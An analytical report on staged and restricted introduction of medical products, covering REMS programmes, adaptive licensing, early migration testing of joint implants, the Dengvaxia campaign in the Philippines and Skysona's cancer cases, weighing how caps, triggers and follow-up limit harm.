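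The paperwork for clozapine may have kept some patients from a treatment that had no good substitute. The FDA expects access to improve now, but its notice does not estimate how many people went without the drug. But restrictions are not always the main obstacle. In *FDA Drops REMS, a Plan to Reduce Risk for CAR-T in CLL* (2025), the CLL Society, a leukaemia patients' group, welcomes the CAR-T decision but expects little immediate effect, because the therapy is still expensive and few hospitals offer it.

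The rules also do not prevent all use outside the approved group. Doctors in the natalizumab programmes confirm that they understand the approved uses, and that patients should not take other immunosuppressants at the same time. The FDA evidently expects several kinds of lapse. In a 2023 letter, it told Biogen to report how many patients were taking other immunosuppressants anyway. Biogen must also count infusions given to people who had not enrolled, infusions given outside the authorised period, and patients lost to follow-up after they stopped treatment.

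It is unclear whether TOUCH reduced the number of people harmed by PML. The rate rose from 2011 to 2017, but patients were also taking the drug for longer, so the rise does not show that the program failed. By February 2024, the worldwide rate had fallen to 3.43 per 1,000, according to Glenn and colleagues. Antibody testing and longer intervals between infusions may explain much of the fall, but so may the inclusion of newer patients who have not yet reached the riskiest years of treatment.

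TOUCH protects patients mainly by detecting PML early, but its detection is incomplete. Lindå and von Heijne describe a man who had received 44 infusions when a routine brain scan revealed PML. He had no new neurological symptoms, so a symptom checklist might well have missed the disease. Early diagnosis improves the outcome, and Lindå and von Heijne recommend scans every three months for antibody-positive patients after two years of treatment. The Tyruko form prompts doctors to consider periodic scans but does not require them.

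Good evidence that such programmes reduce harm is scarce. A REMS applies to every American user of a drug, so there is no comparison group of users outside the programme within the country, and researchers rarely test the individual requirements. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* describes an exception, a randomised trial of the agreement form that patients must sign before taking the abortion drug mifepristone. Patients who had read and signed the form knew no more about the treatment than patients who answered the same questions before seeing it. The trial did not measure injuries, but the main purpose of such a form is to inform patients.

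The end of the clozapine programme could provide better evidence. If deaths from low white blood cell counts stay about the same while more people take the drug, the compulsory reports probably did little to prevent them. But those reports have stopped, and voluntary reporting is a poor replacement. Sabol and colleagues estimate that about 1% of side effects reach the FDA's database. The agency will need to use hospital and insurance records instead, as it did when it decided to end the programme.

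## Widening access in planned steps: drugs and joint implants

The rules of a restricted programme usually stay much the same until the regulator ends them, as the FDA did for clozapine. Under adaptive licensing, the company and the regulator agree before the first sale on who will receive a drug first, what data the company will collect, and when the regulator will decide whether more people may receive it.

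The idea developed at NEWDIGS, a consortium of drug companies, regulators, insurers and patients. *Adaptive licensing* (2012), an early statement of the idea, argues against ordinary licensing because it treats a drug as experimental until the moment of approval and as fully vetted afterwards, although nobody learns anything new about the drug at that moment.

In the 2015 version by Eichler and colleagues, the first trials are small, and the first licence typically covers a narrow group of people with a serious disease and poor alternatives. The company then tests the drug in other groups and follows existing patients through registries and health records. At each planned review, the regulator can widen or narrow the licence, and insurers can change whom they pay for. Meanwhile, both try to stop doctors from prescribing the drug outside the licensed group. The regulator can restrict who may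 prescribe it, and insurers can refuse to pay.

Eichler and colleagues see ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis, as an early example. It acts on the protein made by a gene with more than 1,900 known mutations, and may work well for some of them and badly for others. Randomised trials are feasible only for the more common mutations. The company and European regulators therefore agreed on a plan that combines randomised trials for some groups with weaker kinds of study for others. Evidence for the rarest mutations may come only after years of ordinary use.

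### Fewer people harmed, on less evidence

Eichler and colleagues expect adaptive licensing to harm fewer people than the conventional system, even though it starts with less evidence. They distinguish a drug's inherent risk, the chance that it harms a given patient, from its realised risk, the number of people it harms. Regulators cannot change the inherent risk, but they can reduce the realised risk by limiting use and reacting quickly.

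Suppose a drug harms 1 in 100 users, and doctors need a year after the first cases to recognise the problem and stop prescribing it. Under an ordinary licence, the company tests the drug on 1,000 people for two years and then sells it to 50,000 new patients a year. Under an adaptive licence, it tests the drug on 300 people for one year and then sells it to 2,000 new patients a year. In both cases, nobody follows the trial participants after the trial ends. The next table gives the expected number of people harmed, including trial participants.

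| Delay before harm | Licence | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Ordinary | 2,010 |
| 3 years | Adaptive, and the limits hold | 83 |
| 3 years | Adaptive, but 10,000 other people a year also get the drug | 483 |
| 3 years | Adaptive, but sales rise to 50,000 a year after two years | 1,043 |
| 18 months | Ordinary | 10 |
| 18 months | Adaptive, and the limits hold | 53 |

If the harm takes three years to appear, neither trial detects it, and the adaptive licence does far better because few people have started the drug. About half of that advantage disappears if the regulator widens the licence after two good years, before any user has reached the third. If the harm takes 18 months, the adaptive licence does worse, because the longer trial would have kept the drug off the market. So the claim holds only for harms that appear too slowly for either trial to detect, and only if the regulator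 can enforce the limits and waits long enough before relaxing them.

It also depends on doctors noticing the harm and regulators acting on it. Eichler and colleagues argue that doctors have become much better at noticing. Doctors linked thalidomide to limb defects only after around 10,000 affected babies had been born, but they linked natalizumab to PML after three cases. Sweden's regulator began to investigate the 2009 flu vaccine Pandemrix after six reports of narcolepsy. But the mass vaccination was over by then, so even a very quick reaction could protect few people.

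PML and narcolepsy are also rare, so a handful of cases stands out. Eichler and colleagues concede that regulators are much worse at detecting a small increase in a common illness, such as heart attacks among people with diabetes. *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation* (Davis, Lexchin and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of pioglitazone, a diabetes drug approved in Europe in 2000. More than a dozen observational studies had failed to settle whether it causes bladder cancer.

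Eichler and colleagues admit that governments find it hard to act on the evidence by removing a drug from the market or stopping payment for it. They also note that American doctors' freedom to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses conflicts with the plan. They suggest starting with diseases that only a few specialist centres treat. This seems sensible, because a regulator can probably supervise a few hospitals much better than thousands of family doctors.

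### The European pilot

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tried out the idea from March 2014 as "adaptive pathways". It asked companies to propose drugs still in development, with a plan for widening their use in stages. EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, a press release on the final report, reports that companies submitted 62 applications and the agency chose 18 for detailed meetings. Six received formal advice jointly from EMA and the bodies that assess whether drugs are worth paying for, and a seventh received advice from EMA alone. According to RAPS, the six were two drugs for cancer, two for blood disorders, one for infections and one for heart disease.

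EMA judged most of the proposals unsuitable. Nicotera, Sferrazza and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Iterative Development of Medicines Through the European Medicine Agency's Adaptive Pathway* that many companies applied too late. The agency wanted to discuss plans before mid-stage trials began, while companies could still change them. Some companies apparently saw the scheme as a last resort for drugs that might not get an ordinary licence.

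Davis and colleagues point out that the pilot ended before any of its drugs had reached the market. It therefore tested whether companies, regulators and insurers could agree on a plan, but provided no evidence about how many patients such a plan would harm. In a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2016), Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, IQWiG, complained that the final report lacked detail even about the seven plans.

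Zynteglo, a gene therapy for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, was one pilot drug that did reach the market. RAPS reports that in 2019 it received a conditional authorisation for patients aged 12 and over who needed transfusions and had no matching stem cell donor, and that it was priced at €1.575 million. The manufacturer gave up the authorisation in 2022 for commercial reasons, so Zynteglo provides little evidence of how well the planned steps would have worked.

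### The critics and what remains

Davis and colleagues object to nearly every step. Almost half of the drugs that succeed in mid-stage trials fail in the final stage, so a licence based on mid-stage results would often be a mistake. The promised follow-up can also take years. EMA approved the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline in 2014, although a trial had found five times as many deaths among patients who took it, and gave the company until 2022 to report on the drug's long-term effect on mortality. Once doctors and patients regard a drug as a breakthrough, it is hard to confine it to a small group or withdraw it.

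EMA had already answered many of these points in *Adaptive pathways* (2016), a reply to an earlier letter from a group that included several of the same critics. Eichler, the agency's senior medical officer, and another official signed the reply. They insisted that every drug would still have to show more benefit than risk for a defined group of patients, and that the agency had accepted only about a third of the applicants because it wanted to "pick the winners". They also cited a study that found no more safety alerts or withdrawals after early approvals than after ordinary ones. But that study came out in 2011, only five years after the European Union introduced conditional authorisation, which left little time for slow harms to appear.

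The two sides also disagreed about whether companies complete their follow-up studies. EMA relied on another 2011 study, which it had led, showing that companies generally complied well. Davis and colleagues cited later research in which half of the studies for conditionally approved drugs were substantially delayed. The later research seems more relevant because it covers the drugs most like those in the pilot.

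EMA admitted that doctors had sometimes ignored warnings, but argued that well-designed risk plans could limit use effectively, and cited two recent examples. Davis and colleagues answered that both rested on fairly small surveys. The agency also conceded that, under European law, obligations after approval bind only the company. The promised reduction in injuries depends mainly on doctors, hospitals and insurers, whom the plan cannot bind. Nicotera and colleagues add that some European countries are much less able than others to keep prescriptions within the licence.

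The agency refused to stop accepting applications, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Defends Adaptive Pathways Against Fresh Attack Following Pilot Report*, but stressed that adaptive pathways was not a new kind of licence. After a workshop in December 2016, it planned to work the proposals into the existing system, according to its *Adaptive pathways* page. The approach survives mainly as early joint advice, along with the option of licensing a drug for a small group and extending the licence later. Companies could already do both before the pilot. Enforced limits on use, which account for most of the saving in the table, did not become a general rule.

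Palm, Phares and Hirsch (2025), three NEWDIGS members, describe the outcome in *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation*. They credit their work with leading to the European pilot and to a research consortium that studied it, but acknowledge that they had no framework for measuring the work's overall effect. The claim about realised risk remains a plausible prediction that nobody has properly tested.

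### The ASR hip

Delayed harm is harder to deal with in artificial joints than in drugs. A hip or knee replacement can work well for years before it fails, and the patient cannot simply stop using it. The usual remedy is a second operation, called a revision, to replace some or all of the parts.

The ASR hip, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, went into wide use before anybody had long-term results. Its metal ball moved against a metal cup. DePuy began selling it outside the United States in 2003. In 2005, the FDA cleared a version for total hip replacement without requiring a trial in patients, because it was similar enough to devices already on sale. Such gaps in evidence were not unusual. *Association of acetabular implants with sensitive radiographic surveillance on revision rates* (Cho, Abrahams and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found that 24% of the hip replacements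 available in the United Kingdom had no published evidence of effectiveness, partly because of similar rules.

Metal particles wore off the ASR joint and damaged the surrounding tissue in many patients. Australia's joint registry reported unusually high revision rates from 2007, and DePuy withdrew the implant there at the end of 2009. DePuy recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales found that 12% to 13% of patients had needed a revision within five years. By then, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR joints. If the same rate applied everywhere, more than 11,000 people needed another operation within five years, and more failures followed later. If DePuy had stopped at 1,000 patients until all of them had had the implant for five years, about 125 people would have needed another operation in that time.

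### Measuring movement in the first two years

Surgeons had been proposing a more gradual introduction since the 1980s. *RSA prediction of high failure rate for the uncoated Interax TKA* (Pijls, Nieuwenhuijse and colleagues, 2012) sets out the usual sequence. Engineers first test the new joint on machines. Surgeons at several hospitals then fit it in small groups of patients and measure its movement for two years. If it stays in place, larger studies compare it with established designs. It goes on general sale only after those studies, and national registries then record how long it lasts.

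The two-year stage relies on radiostereometric analysis (RSA). During the operation, the surgeon places tiny beads of tantalum, a metal that shows up clearly on X-rays, in the bone around the implant. Two X-ray tubes photograph the joint from different angles, and software calculates the position of the implant relative to the beads. Researchers repeat this at later visits to measure how far the implant has moved. *Notes on the use and interpretation of radiostereometric analysis* (Derbyshire, Prescott and Porter, 2009) reports systematic errors of only a few hundredths of a millimetre in laboratory tests, with slightly larger ones in the direction towards or away from the X-ray plate.

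Early movement can predict later loosening because a successful implant usually settles and then stops moving. An uncemented implant may shift by a millimetre or more in the first months, but bone then grows into its surface and holds it in place. If it is still moving in the second year, the bone has probably not bonded firmly to it, and the movement itself can prevent that bond. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a study in which hip stems whose heads had sunk by more than 1.2 mm after two years had a more than 50% chance of needing a revision.

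The Interax knee is probably the clearest success for the method. In a randomised trial, researchers compared versions of its shinbone component that were fixed with cement, with a mineral coating, or with neither. The uncoated version moved most and was still moving at 0.19 mm a year in the second year, when the coated version had practically stopped. Although only 44 patients had the cemented or uncoated version, the researchers predicted that the uncoated one would often fail.

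Pijls and colleagues later combined three studies of these two versions, covering 349 knees. Surgeons had revised or recommended revising 30 of them because of loosening, and 27 of the 30 were uncoated. The odds of failure were about three times as high without cement (margin of error 1.4 to 7.2). Neither of the two larger studies, of 96 and 209 knees, had found a clear difference on its own. One of the three studies followed the original trial's patients, so the confirmation was not entirely independent, but that study contributed only three of the 30 failures.

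The manufacturer withdrew the uncoated version after the movement results appeared. But many of the operations in the larger studies had already taken place, so the trial mostly confirmed that the method could have protected patients if researchers had used it first.

### How many patients, and how much movement

RSA needs few patients because every implant provides a measurement, whether or not it fails. Groups of 15 to 25 are common. That is enough to expose a very bad design, but Derbyshire and colleagues warn against drawing broader conclusions from so few patients. If 1 implant in 15 moves enough to predict failure, the true share among all patients could be from 0.2% to 32%.

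They calculated how many patients it takes to be confident that no more than 10% of implants will fail within ten years, which was then the usual standard for hips. The sample must include 36 patients if none of their implants moves too much, and 54 if one does. They recommended 50. Cho and colleagues put the current benchmark at about 5%, which by the same method would require 72 patients even if no implant moved too much. All of these sample sizes assume that early movement identifies every implant that will fail.

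For knee implants, the traditional warning sign is average movement of more than 0.2 mm during the second year. In *Tibial migration of a novel cementless total knee arthroplasty*, Naudie, Lanting and colleagues (2026) applied this limit to a new uncemented knee in 30 patients. They measured the movement of whichever part of the implant had moved most in each patient. The average increased by 0.095 mm in the second year, and they concluded that the risk of loosening was low.

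That conclusion may be a little too strong. The results varied more than twice as much between patients as the researchers had assumed when choosing the group size, so the true average could plausibly be as high as 0.32 mm. The researchers also mention newer limits based on the first six months, under which an uncemented knee is acceptable below 1.10 mm and unacceptable above 1.55 mm. The new knee averaged 1.02 mm, but the first measurement took place six weeks after surgery, so it missed any earlier movement.

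No single limit on movement suits every design. Some cemented hip stems are smooth and tapered, and are designed to sink slightly into the cement. One of these, the Exeter, is widely used, although *Radiostereometry and new prostheses* (Valstar, Kaptein and Nelissen, 2012) mentions a study in which it was still moving after ten years. Derbyshire and colleagues suggest looking at how fast such a stem is moving after two or three years instead of how far it has moved in total.

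A two-year study also takes much longer than two years to produce results. Surgeons operated on the first patient in the study by Naudie and colleagues in May 2022, and the results appeared in September 2026. That is still much faster than waiting ten years for revision rates. The Dutch Orthopaedic Society's guideline called for RSA studies of every new hip before larger trials could start.

### Ratings that rise with follow-up

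Britain's Orthopaedic Data Evaluation Panel (ODEP) rates implants so that hospitals can see how long each one has been under observation. Manufacturers submit their results, and the panel awards a number for the years of follow-up (levels include 3, 5, 7, 10, 13 and 15) and a letter for the strength of the evidence. An implant rated 10A*, for example, has strong evidence over ten years. A new implant can enter the scheme before it has three years of results, and its rating can rise as its first patients reach each follow-up level.

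This process avoids the mistake of raising a cap in line with enrolment, because a company cannot speed it up by selling more implants. But the ratings do not themselves limit how many people receive a new implant, so they protect patients only if surgeons and hospitals restrict the use of low-rated implants.

Cho and colleagues cite a study in which hip implants with an ODEP rating had lower revision rates after three, five and ten years than unrated implants. This is encouraging, but some difference is expected because ODEP considers revision rates when it awards ratings.

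### Do tested implants last longer?

Two registry studies published in February 2026 compared implants that had undergone early-movement studies (RSA) with implants that had not. The first, *The long-term revision risk of RSA-tested and non-RSA-tested TKA implants* (van der Lelij, Pijls and colleagues, 2026), covers 187,743 knee replacements performed in the Netherlands between 2007 and 2016. The researchers counted an implant as tested if a published RSA study of the same brand and fixation type had appeared before the operation. They looked only at major revisions, in which surgeons replace the thighbone component, the shinbone component, or both.

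Cho and colleagues studied hip cups, the part of the implant that sits in the pelvis. They used published reports from registries in Australia, the Netherlands, Finland, the United Kingdom and the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. They counted a cup as tested if a published study had measured its movement with RSA or a simpler method that uses ordinary X-rays. In their main analysis, they included 29 tested and 82 untested designs (the abstract gives 86 untested) and counted revisions for any reason.

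| Implants and follow-up | Revised, tested designs | Revised, untested designs |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch knees, 5 years | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dutch knees, 10 years | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Dutch knees, 10 years, loosening only | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Hip cups, all five registries, 5 years | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Hip cups, all five registries, 10 years | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Australia, 10 years | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Netherlands, 10 years | 4.5% | 4.5% |
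| Finland, 10 years | 8.4% | 13% |
| United Kingdom, 10 years | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| Emilia-Romagna, 10 years | 5.7% | 5.2% |

The knee results are the opposite of what supporters of early testing would expect. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, van der Lelij and colleagues found that tested knees had a 14% lower revision rate than other knees in the first two years, a 14% higher rate from year two to year seven, and about twice the rate from year seven to year ten. Stricter definitions of a tested knee did not make the results more favorable. When the researchers required an exact match with the design in the RSA study, the ten-year revision rates were 4.0% for tested knees and 3.3% for the others.

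For hip cups, Cho and colleagues used a model to estimate a difference of 1.8 percentage points in favour of tested designs after ten years, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 2.3. But the difference comes almost entirely from the registries in Finland and the United Kingdom, and there was no clear difference in the other three.

The Dutch study is less prone to confounding because it used records of individual patients. Patients with tested and untested knee implants were similar in age, sex, diagnosis and general health, and comparing similar patients did not change the result. The researchers could not rule out differences between surgeons, and data on weight and smoking were missing for many patients. Follow-up ended at the start of 2022, so only people operated on before 2012 could have completed ten years, and the late results depend mostly on them.

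Cho and colleagues had only averages for each combination of cup and stem. They could not adjust for patients' age or health, the materials that rub together in the joint, or when a design came into use. Large companies can afford movement studies more easily, and may also make better implants for other reasons. Some companies may have tested a bad cup and never published the result. Researchers sometimes included a cup because it was already a trusted standard for comparison, so its good record came before the test. Cho and colleagues expect confounding to affect both groups similarly, but several of these problems would favour the tested group. They accept that their study does not prove that testing reduces revisions.

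Both studies classified implants by whether they had been tested, not by whether they had passed, so the Dutch result does not prove that testing is useless either. The worst tested knee in the Dutch study was the cemented Optetrak, with 9.1% revised after ten years. Its RSA study appeared in 2004, but researchers did not propose limits for acceptable movement until 2012. By those limits, the Optetrak would have counted as at risk. Judging by the margin of error on its revision rate, it made up at least about 3% of the tested knees, which is enough to explain roughly half of the difference in ten-year revision rates between tested and untested knees.

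Van der Lelij and colleagues also note that Dutch surgeons had long reviewed the evidence on implants together, and later used ODEP ratings. If this had already kept most bad designs out of the country, early testing had less room to improve results. A better study would compare designs that passed early testing with designs that failed it, but surgeons tend to stop using designs that fail, as happened with the uncoated Interax.

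### Failures that early movement does not predict

Even a perfect test for loosening would miss many failures. Among Dutch knees, loosening was involved in about half of the ten-year revisions of tested implants and fewer than half of the revisions of the others. Early movement has not been associated with infection or with wear of the plastic insert, and it is a poor guide to patient satisfaction. One person in the study by Naudie and colleagues needed another operation after 16 months for a stiff, painful knee, although the parts fixed to the bone could stay in place.

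RSA might not have caught the problem with the ASR hip. Danish surgeons tracked the part fixed to the thighbone in 19 patients and reported in 2012 that it had not moved significantly after the first year. They concluded that early movement was not how the ASR failed. Blood tests for cobalt and chromium could have given a better warning, but only if somebody had thought to look for metal wear. A cap on the number of patients would have limited the harm even if nobody had looked for it.

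A test can also go out of date when the product changes. From 2004, the manufacturer of the Optetrak packed plastic inserts in bags that lacked one of the intended barriers against oxygen. Oxygen can make the plastic wear faster, and the debris can destroy bone and loosen the implant. The patients in the RSA study had received their implants before 2004, so their X-rays could not have revealed the problem.

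## Stopping, and following the people already exposed

When DePuy recalled the ASR hip, tens of thousands of patients already had one, and the recall did not remove their implants. Like a halt in sales of the joint tablet, the recall came too late for people already exposed.

Even a quick halt can come after many people have been exposed. In June 2026, Brazil suspended a new single-dose dengue vaccine after two suspicious deaths, about seven months after approving it. The Star's *Brazil suspends new dengue vaccine after two suspicious deaths* (2026) reports that 501,044 people had received it between January and May. Anvisa (2026), the Brazilian regulator, is setting up an expert panel to investigate. There is no sign that this vaccine causes a slow harm, but if it did, the halt would have come too late to prevent the exposure of half a million people.

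A stopping plan therefore needs a trigger fixed in advance, because a ministry or company that has invested in a product can easily find a reason to wait for one more case. Someone must also have the power to act on the trigger quickly. No one had that power with Makena, which stayed on sale for four years after its failed trial. Finally, the organisers need a way to reach everyone exposed, and some treatment, monitoring or advice to offer them.

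### Dengvaxia: the warnings

Dengue has four types, and a second infection with a different type is more likely to be severe than the first. Scott Halstead, an American dengue researcher, feared that a vaccine could act like a first infection without symptoms. If a vaccinated child had never had dengue, their first real infection would then behave like a second one.

Sanofi Pasteur tested its vaccine, Dengvaxia, on children aged 2 to 16 in ten countries. Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019) report in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* that, in the 25 months after the first dose, vaccinated children aged 9 to 16 had 93% less severe dengue than those on placebo.

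*Dengue vaccine* (López-Gatell, Alpuche-Aranda and colleagues, 2016) describes a result from the third year, first published in 2015. In Asia, vaccinated children who had been 2 to 5 years old at their first dose were about seven times as likely to need hospital treatment for dengue as the control group. The margin of error ran from 1.15 to 314 times, so the true increase could have been slight or very large.

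If the cause was the children's age, older children were safe. But young children are also less likely to have had dengue, so the cause could have been the one Halstead feared, which would endanger never-infected children of any age. The trials could not show which was the cause, because only some participants had given blood before vaccination.

The Philippines approved Dengvaxia in December 2015, and in January 2016 the health secretary, Janette Garin, announced that the country would vaccinate a million schoolchildren. *Philippines defied experts advice in pursuing dengue immunization programme* (Khatun, 2017) carries a Reuters investigation of what followed. On 1 February, the health department's expert council approved the purchase but recommended small pilots and phased expansion, after a survey of dengue in the target areas. The council could not enforce this. The department bought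 three million doses at once and began vaccinating in three regions in April.

In March, the epidemiologist Antonio Dans had led a group of doctors who cited Halstead's research in asking the department to cancel the campaign. Garin later dismissed Halstead's warning as an unproven theory. It was unproven, but the trials that could test it were still running. According to Scientific American's *How the World’s First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster*, new products usually took three to five years to enter the national programme. The World Health Organization (WHO) gave Garin some support, saying that the campaign appeared to meet its criteria, which included high levels of past infection in the area.

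Five months into the campaign, López-Gatell and colleagues pointed out that nobody had set a level of risk that would trigger action, and that it was unclear which independent organisation would analyse the data. Ordinary vaccine surveillance is meant to detect reactions that appear within weeks and do not resemble the disease, but this harm could take years to appear and would look exactly like dengue.

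### Dengvaxia: the halt and the size of the risk

Sanofi found the answer by testing stored blood that all trial participants had given a month after their third dose. It developed a test that could largely distinguish past dengue from the effects of the vaccine. In November 2017, it announced that the vaccine increased the risk of severe dengue in children who had never been infected, and the government suspended the campaign.

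*Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy* (2018) gives the share of children aged 9 to 16 who went to hospital with dengue within five years. The last column applies those rates to the 830,000 vaccinated Filipino children, assuming, as Flasche and colleagues do, that 15% had never been infected.

| Before vaccination | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated | Effect on hospital cases in the Philippines |
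|---|---|---|---|
| Never infected | 1.57% | 1.09% | about 600 more |
| Previously infected | 0.38% | 1.88% | about 10,600 fewer |

These totals are rough, because hospital admission rates varied widely between trial sites. Flasche and colleagues therefore avoid absolute numbers, but they found a similar ratio, with about 18 hospital cases prevented for each one the vaccine caused. For severe dengue, the ratio was about ten to one. *Critics ‘alarmed by lack of interest’ in studying children put at risk* (2019) reports a much more pessimistic estimate by Halstead, that the vaccine could cause severe dengue in about 500 Filipino children a year.

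The harm is also less certain in this age group than readers of the announcement might think. Among never-infected children aged 9 to 16, vaccination multiplied the risk of hospital treatment by an estimated 1.41 (margin of error 0.74 to 2.68). Across the full 2 to 16 age range, the estimate was 1.75 (1.14 to 2.70), which is hard to explain by chance.

*Dengue Vaccine* (2021), a set of recommendations from a US advisory committee, gives the relative risk by year for never-infected children aged 9 to 16. It was 0.77 in the first two years and 2.64 in the third, and then declined. These figures are all imprecise, but they fit the finding by Flasche and colleagues that the extra risk became apparent only about two years after the first dose.

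The Philippine campaign lasted about 20 months. When it stopped, none of its 830,000 children had reached the two-year point, so harms that take that long to develop could still appear in any of them. The government learned of the danger only because the trial participants had started years earlier, as had happened with natalizumab.

Stopping also left many children with only one dose, and nobody knew whether that carried the same risk as three, the number nearly all trial participants had received. By Sanofi's count, about 420,000 Filipino children had received only one dose, but that number was in doubt. WHO's *Safety of dengue vaccine in the Philippines* (2018) reports that over 875,000 children were vaccinated and that about 400,000 of them were in the two-dose group, compared with 49,000 in Sanofi's count.

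### Dengvaxia: the children already vaccinated

Unlike the joint tablet, Dengvaxia put a never-infected child in danger only if the child later caught dengue, and good care early in the illness can save lives. Antonio Dans and Leonila Dans, also an epidemiologist, wanted to test every vaccinated child for past infection. They could then have told the parents of children at higher risk to seek help at the first sign of dengue.

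They struggled to find money for the plan. Flasche and colleagues opposed such testing because doctors would treat severe dengue the same way whatever the result. The test was also imperfect, and a reassuring result could mislead parents, since about half of the severe cases among vaccinated children would occur in those with a past infection. This is a good argument for giving all the families the same advice, but a weaker one against testing a large sample, which could have shown how much harm the campaign had done.

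Sanofi was following more than 10,000 of the vaccinated children for five years, but had not checked whether they had been infected before vaccination. It could therefore count severe cases but could not tell which children the vaccine had put at higher risk.

By March 2018, Sanofi had received reports of 14 deaths from dengue after vaccination. WHO's safety committee concluded that a case the vaccine had caused could not be distinguished from one it had failed to prevent. The time between the last dose and the start of the illness was known for nine of the deaths, and in all nine it was within six months. The trials suggested that most of the extra risk would come later than that.

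The uncertainty itself caused harm. Parents blamed the vaccine for their children's deaths, and prosecutors brought criminal charges. New Hampshire Public Radio (2019) reports that the panic fuelled a measles outbreak that had killed more than 355 people. If many of those people died because parents refused other vaccines, the loss of trust may have caused more child deaths than Dengvaxia did.

### What a pilot could have shown

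If the health department had followed its council's advice and begun with 20,000 children, the vaccine would have caused about 14 extra hospital cases instead of 600. This estimate uses the trial rates, at which about 3,000 of the children would not have been infected before vaccination.

But a pilot would probably not have revealed the danger. Without blood samples from before vaccination, it would have shown only that vaccinated children went to hospital much less often. Even with those samples, researchers would need about 9,000 never-infected children in each of two groups to detect the difference between 1.57% and 1.09% with 80% power. If 15% of children have never been infected, they would have to follow about 120,000 children for five years, half of them unvaccinated.

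A study on the island of Cebu came close to such a pilot. Ylade, Crisostomo and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of single-dose, live, attenuated dengue vaccine in children*, took blood from 2,996 children just before the campaign arrived there. Of these, 1,790 then received one dose and 1,206 received none. Over the next five years, 36 children were hospitalized with confirmed dengue and none had a severe case. Only 320 had never been infected before the study, far too few to measure the extra risk. The study found that a single dose reduced hospitalizations among children with at least two past infections, but gave no clear protection to the others.

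At the trial rates, a pilot of 20,000 children would have prevented about 255 hospital cases, compared with 10,600 for the full campaign. On hospital cases alone, the full campaign was better than a pilot, even with the harm included.

The best argument for a pilot is that it would have gained time. The trial follow-up was due to end between November 2017 and April 2018. After that, the Philippines could have tested children first and vaccinated only those with a past infection, gaining most of the benefit with little of the harm. WHO's advisers recommended such screening in April 2018, and the United States approved Dengvaxia in 2019 only for children with laboratory evidence of past dengue. In GMA Network's *Herbosa cites Dengvaxia lesson as PH mulls approval of Qdenga vaccine*, the Philippine health secretary, Teodoro Herbosa, rules out a mass campaign with the next dengue vaccine and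 calls for blood tests first.

### Skysona: ten cancers among 67 boys

Cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy is a rare inherited disease that destroys the insulation around nerve fibres in boys' brains. Doctors can treat it with blood stem cells from a matched donor. The gene therapy Skysona uses the boy's own stem cells instead. A modified virus inserts a working gene into them in the laboratory, and doctors then return them to his body. The insertion point varies, and if the new gene lands inside a gene that controls growth, the cell may multiply and eventually become a cancer.

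When the FDA approved the gene therapy Skysona in September 2022, 3 of the 67 boys in its trials (4%) had developed a blood cancer or a related bone marrow disease. The agency put a prominent warning on the label and required a 15-year safety study. BioSpace's *Bluebird’s Gene Therapy Skysona Under FDA Safety Probe for Hematologic Malignancies* reports that a study in October 2024 described seven cases and linked them to insertions in cancer genes. The FDA opened an investigation the next month (FDA, 2024).

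By July 2025, FDA (2025) counted 10 cases among the same 67 boys, or 15%, diagnosed between 14 months and 10 years after treatment. No new participants had joined, so the whole increase came from earlier treatments. Allowing for chance, the true rate so far could be between about 7% and 26%, and more cases may follow.

In August 2025, the FDA limited Skysona to boys without a matched donor. It kept the treatment on the market because untreated boys face a devastating disease. According to CGTLive, 81% of trial participants survived four years without developing a major disability or blood cancer or needing a donor transplant.

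A trigger fixed in advance might have led to an earlier decision. Suppose the FDA had decided in 2022 that a cancer rate of 5% was acceptable for boys who had a matched donor. If the true rate were 5%, seven or more cases among 67 boys would occur only about one time in twenty, so the FDA could have set a rule to narrow the licence at the seventh case. That rule would have taken effect by October 2024, ten months before the actual change.

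The boys already treated at least have a monitoring plan. The FDA recommends blood counts every three months for life. It also recommends checking for clonal expansion, in which the descendants of one altered cell take over a growing share of the blood, at least twice in the first year and annually after that. Clonal expansion can serve as an early marker because the danger was known in advance. The cancers can be treated, but treatment is risky. Nine of the ten boys had donor transplants for their cancers, one boy died of causes related to treatment, and another relapsed and needed further treatment.

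Because the first group treated with Skysona was small, few boys were harmed, yet the group was still large enough to reveal the cancer risk. If 10,000 boys had received it before the later cases appeared, about 1,500 might have developed cancer. The group was small mainly because the disease is rare, not because a regulator had capped it. It revealed the risk because the cancer was common among treated boys. If the cancer had affected only 1 in 1,000, a group of 67 would have had only a 6% chance of revealing it. Researchers could also examine the cancer cells and find the inserted gene, so they did not need a large comparison group to connect the cases with the treatment.

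Dengvaxia's trial participants were also a first group that supplied the knowledge. Studying them first could not limit the damage because the Philippines expanded vaccination before their results were complete. A pilot there would have limited the damage but added little knowledge.

### Fifteen years of follow-up

The FDA expects manufacturers to follow patients for up to 15 years, depending on the risk, after treatments that can insert genes into a patient's DNA or edit it. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* lists what manufacturers should record, including deaths, new cancers, and neurological and autoimmune problems.

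Shorter follow-up can miss cancers. *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* describes a child treated for ADA-SCID, a severe inherited immune deficiency. Routine checks were normal for four and a half years, but the child developed leukaemia about two months later.

Keeping in touch with patients for that long is difficult. In the Cebu study, 7.3% of the children did not complete five years, even though researchers contacted families every month. At that rate, a 15-year study would lose about 20% of its participants. Among 67 boys, that would be 13, more than the number known to have cancer. If those who leave are sicker or healthier than the rest, the measured cancer rate will also be wrong. Rare diseases complicate follow-up further. According to *Gene therapy in rare diseases*, a dedicated ADA-SCID registry would be unusual because most patients are treated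 at transplant centres that already report to larger registries.

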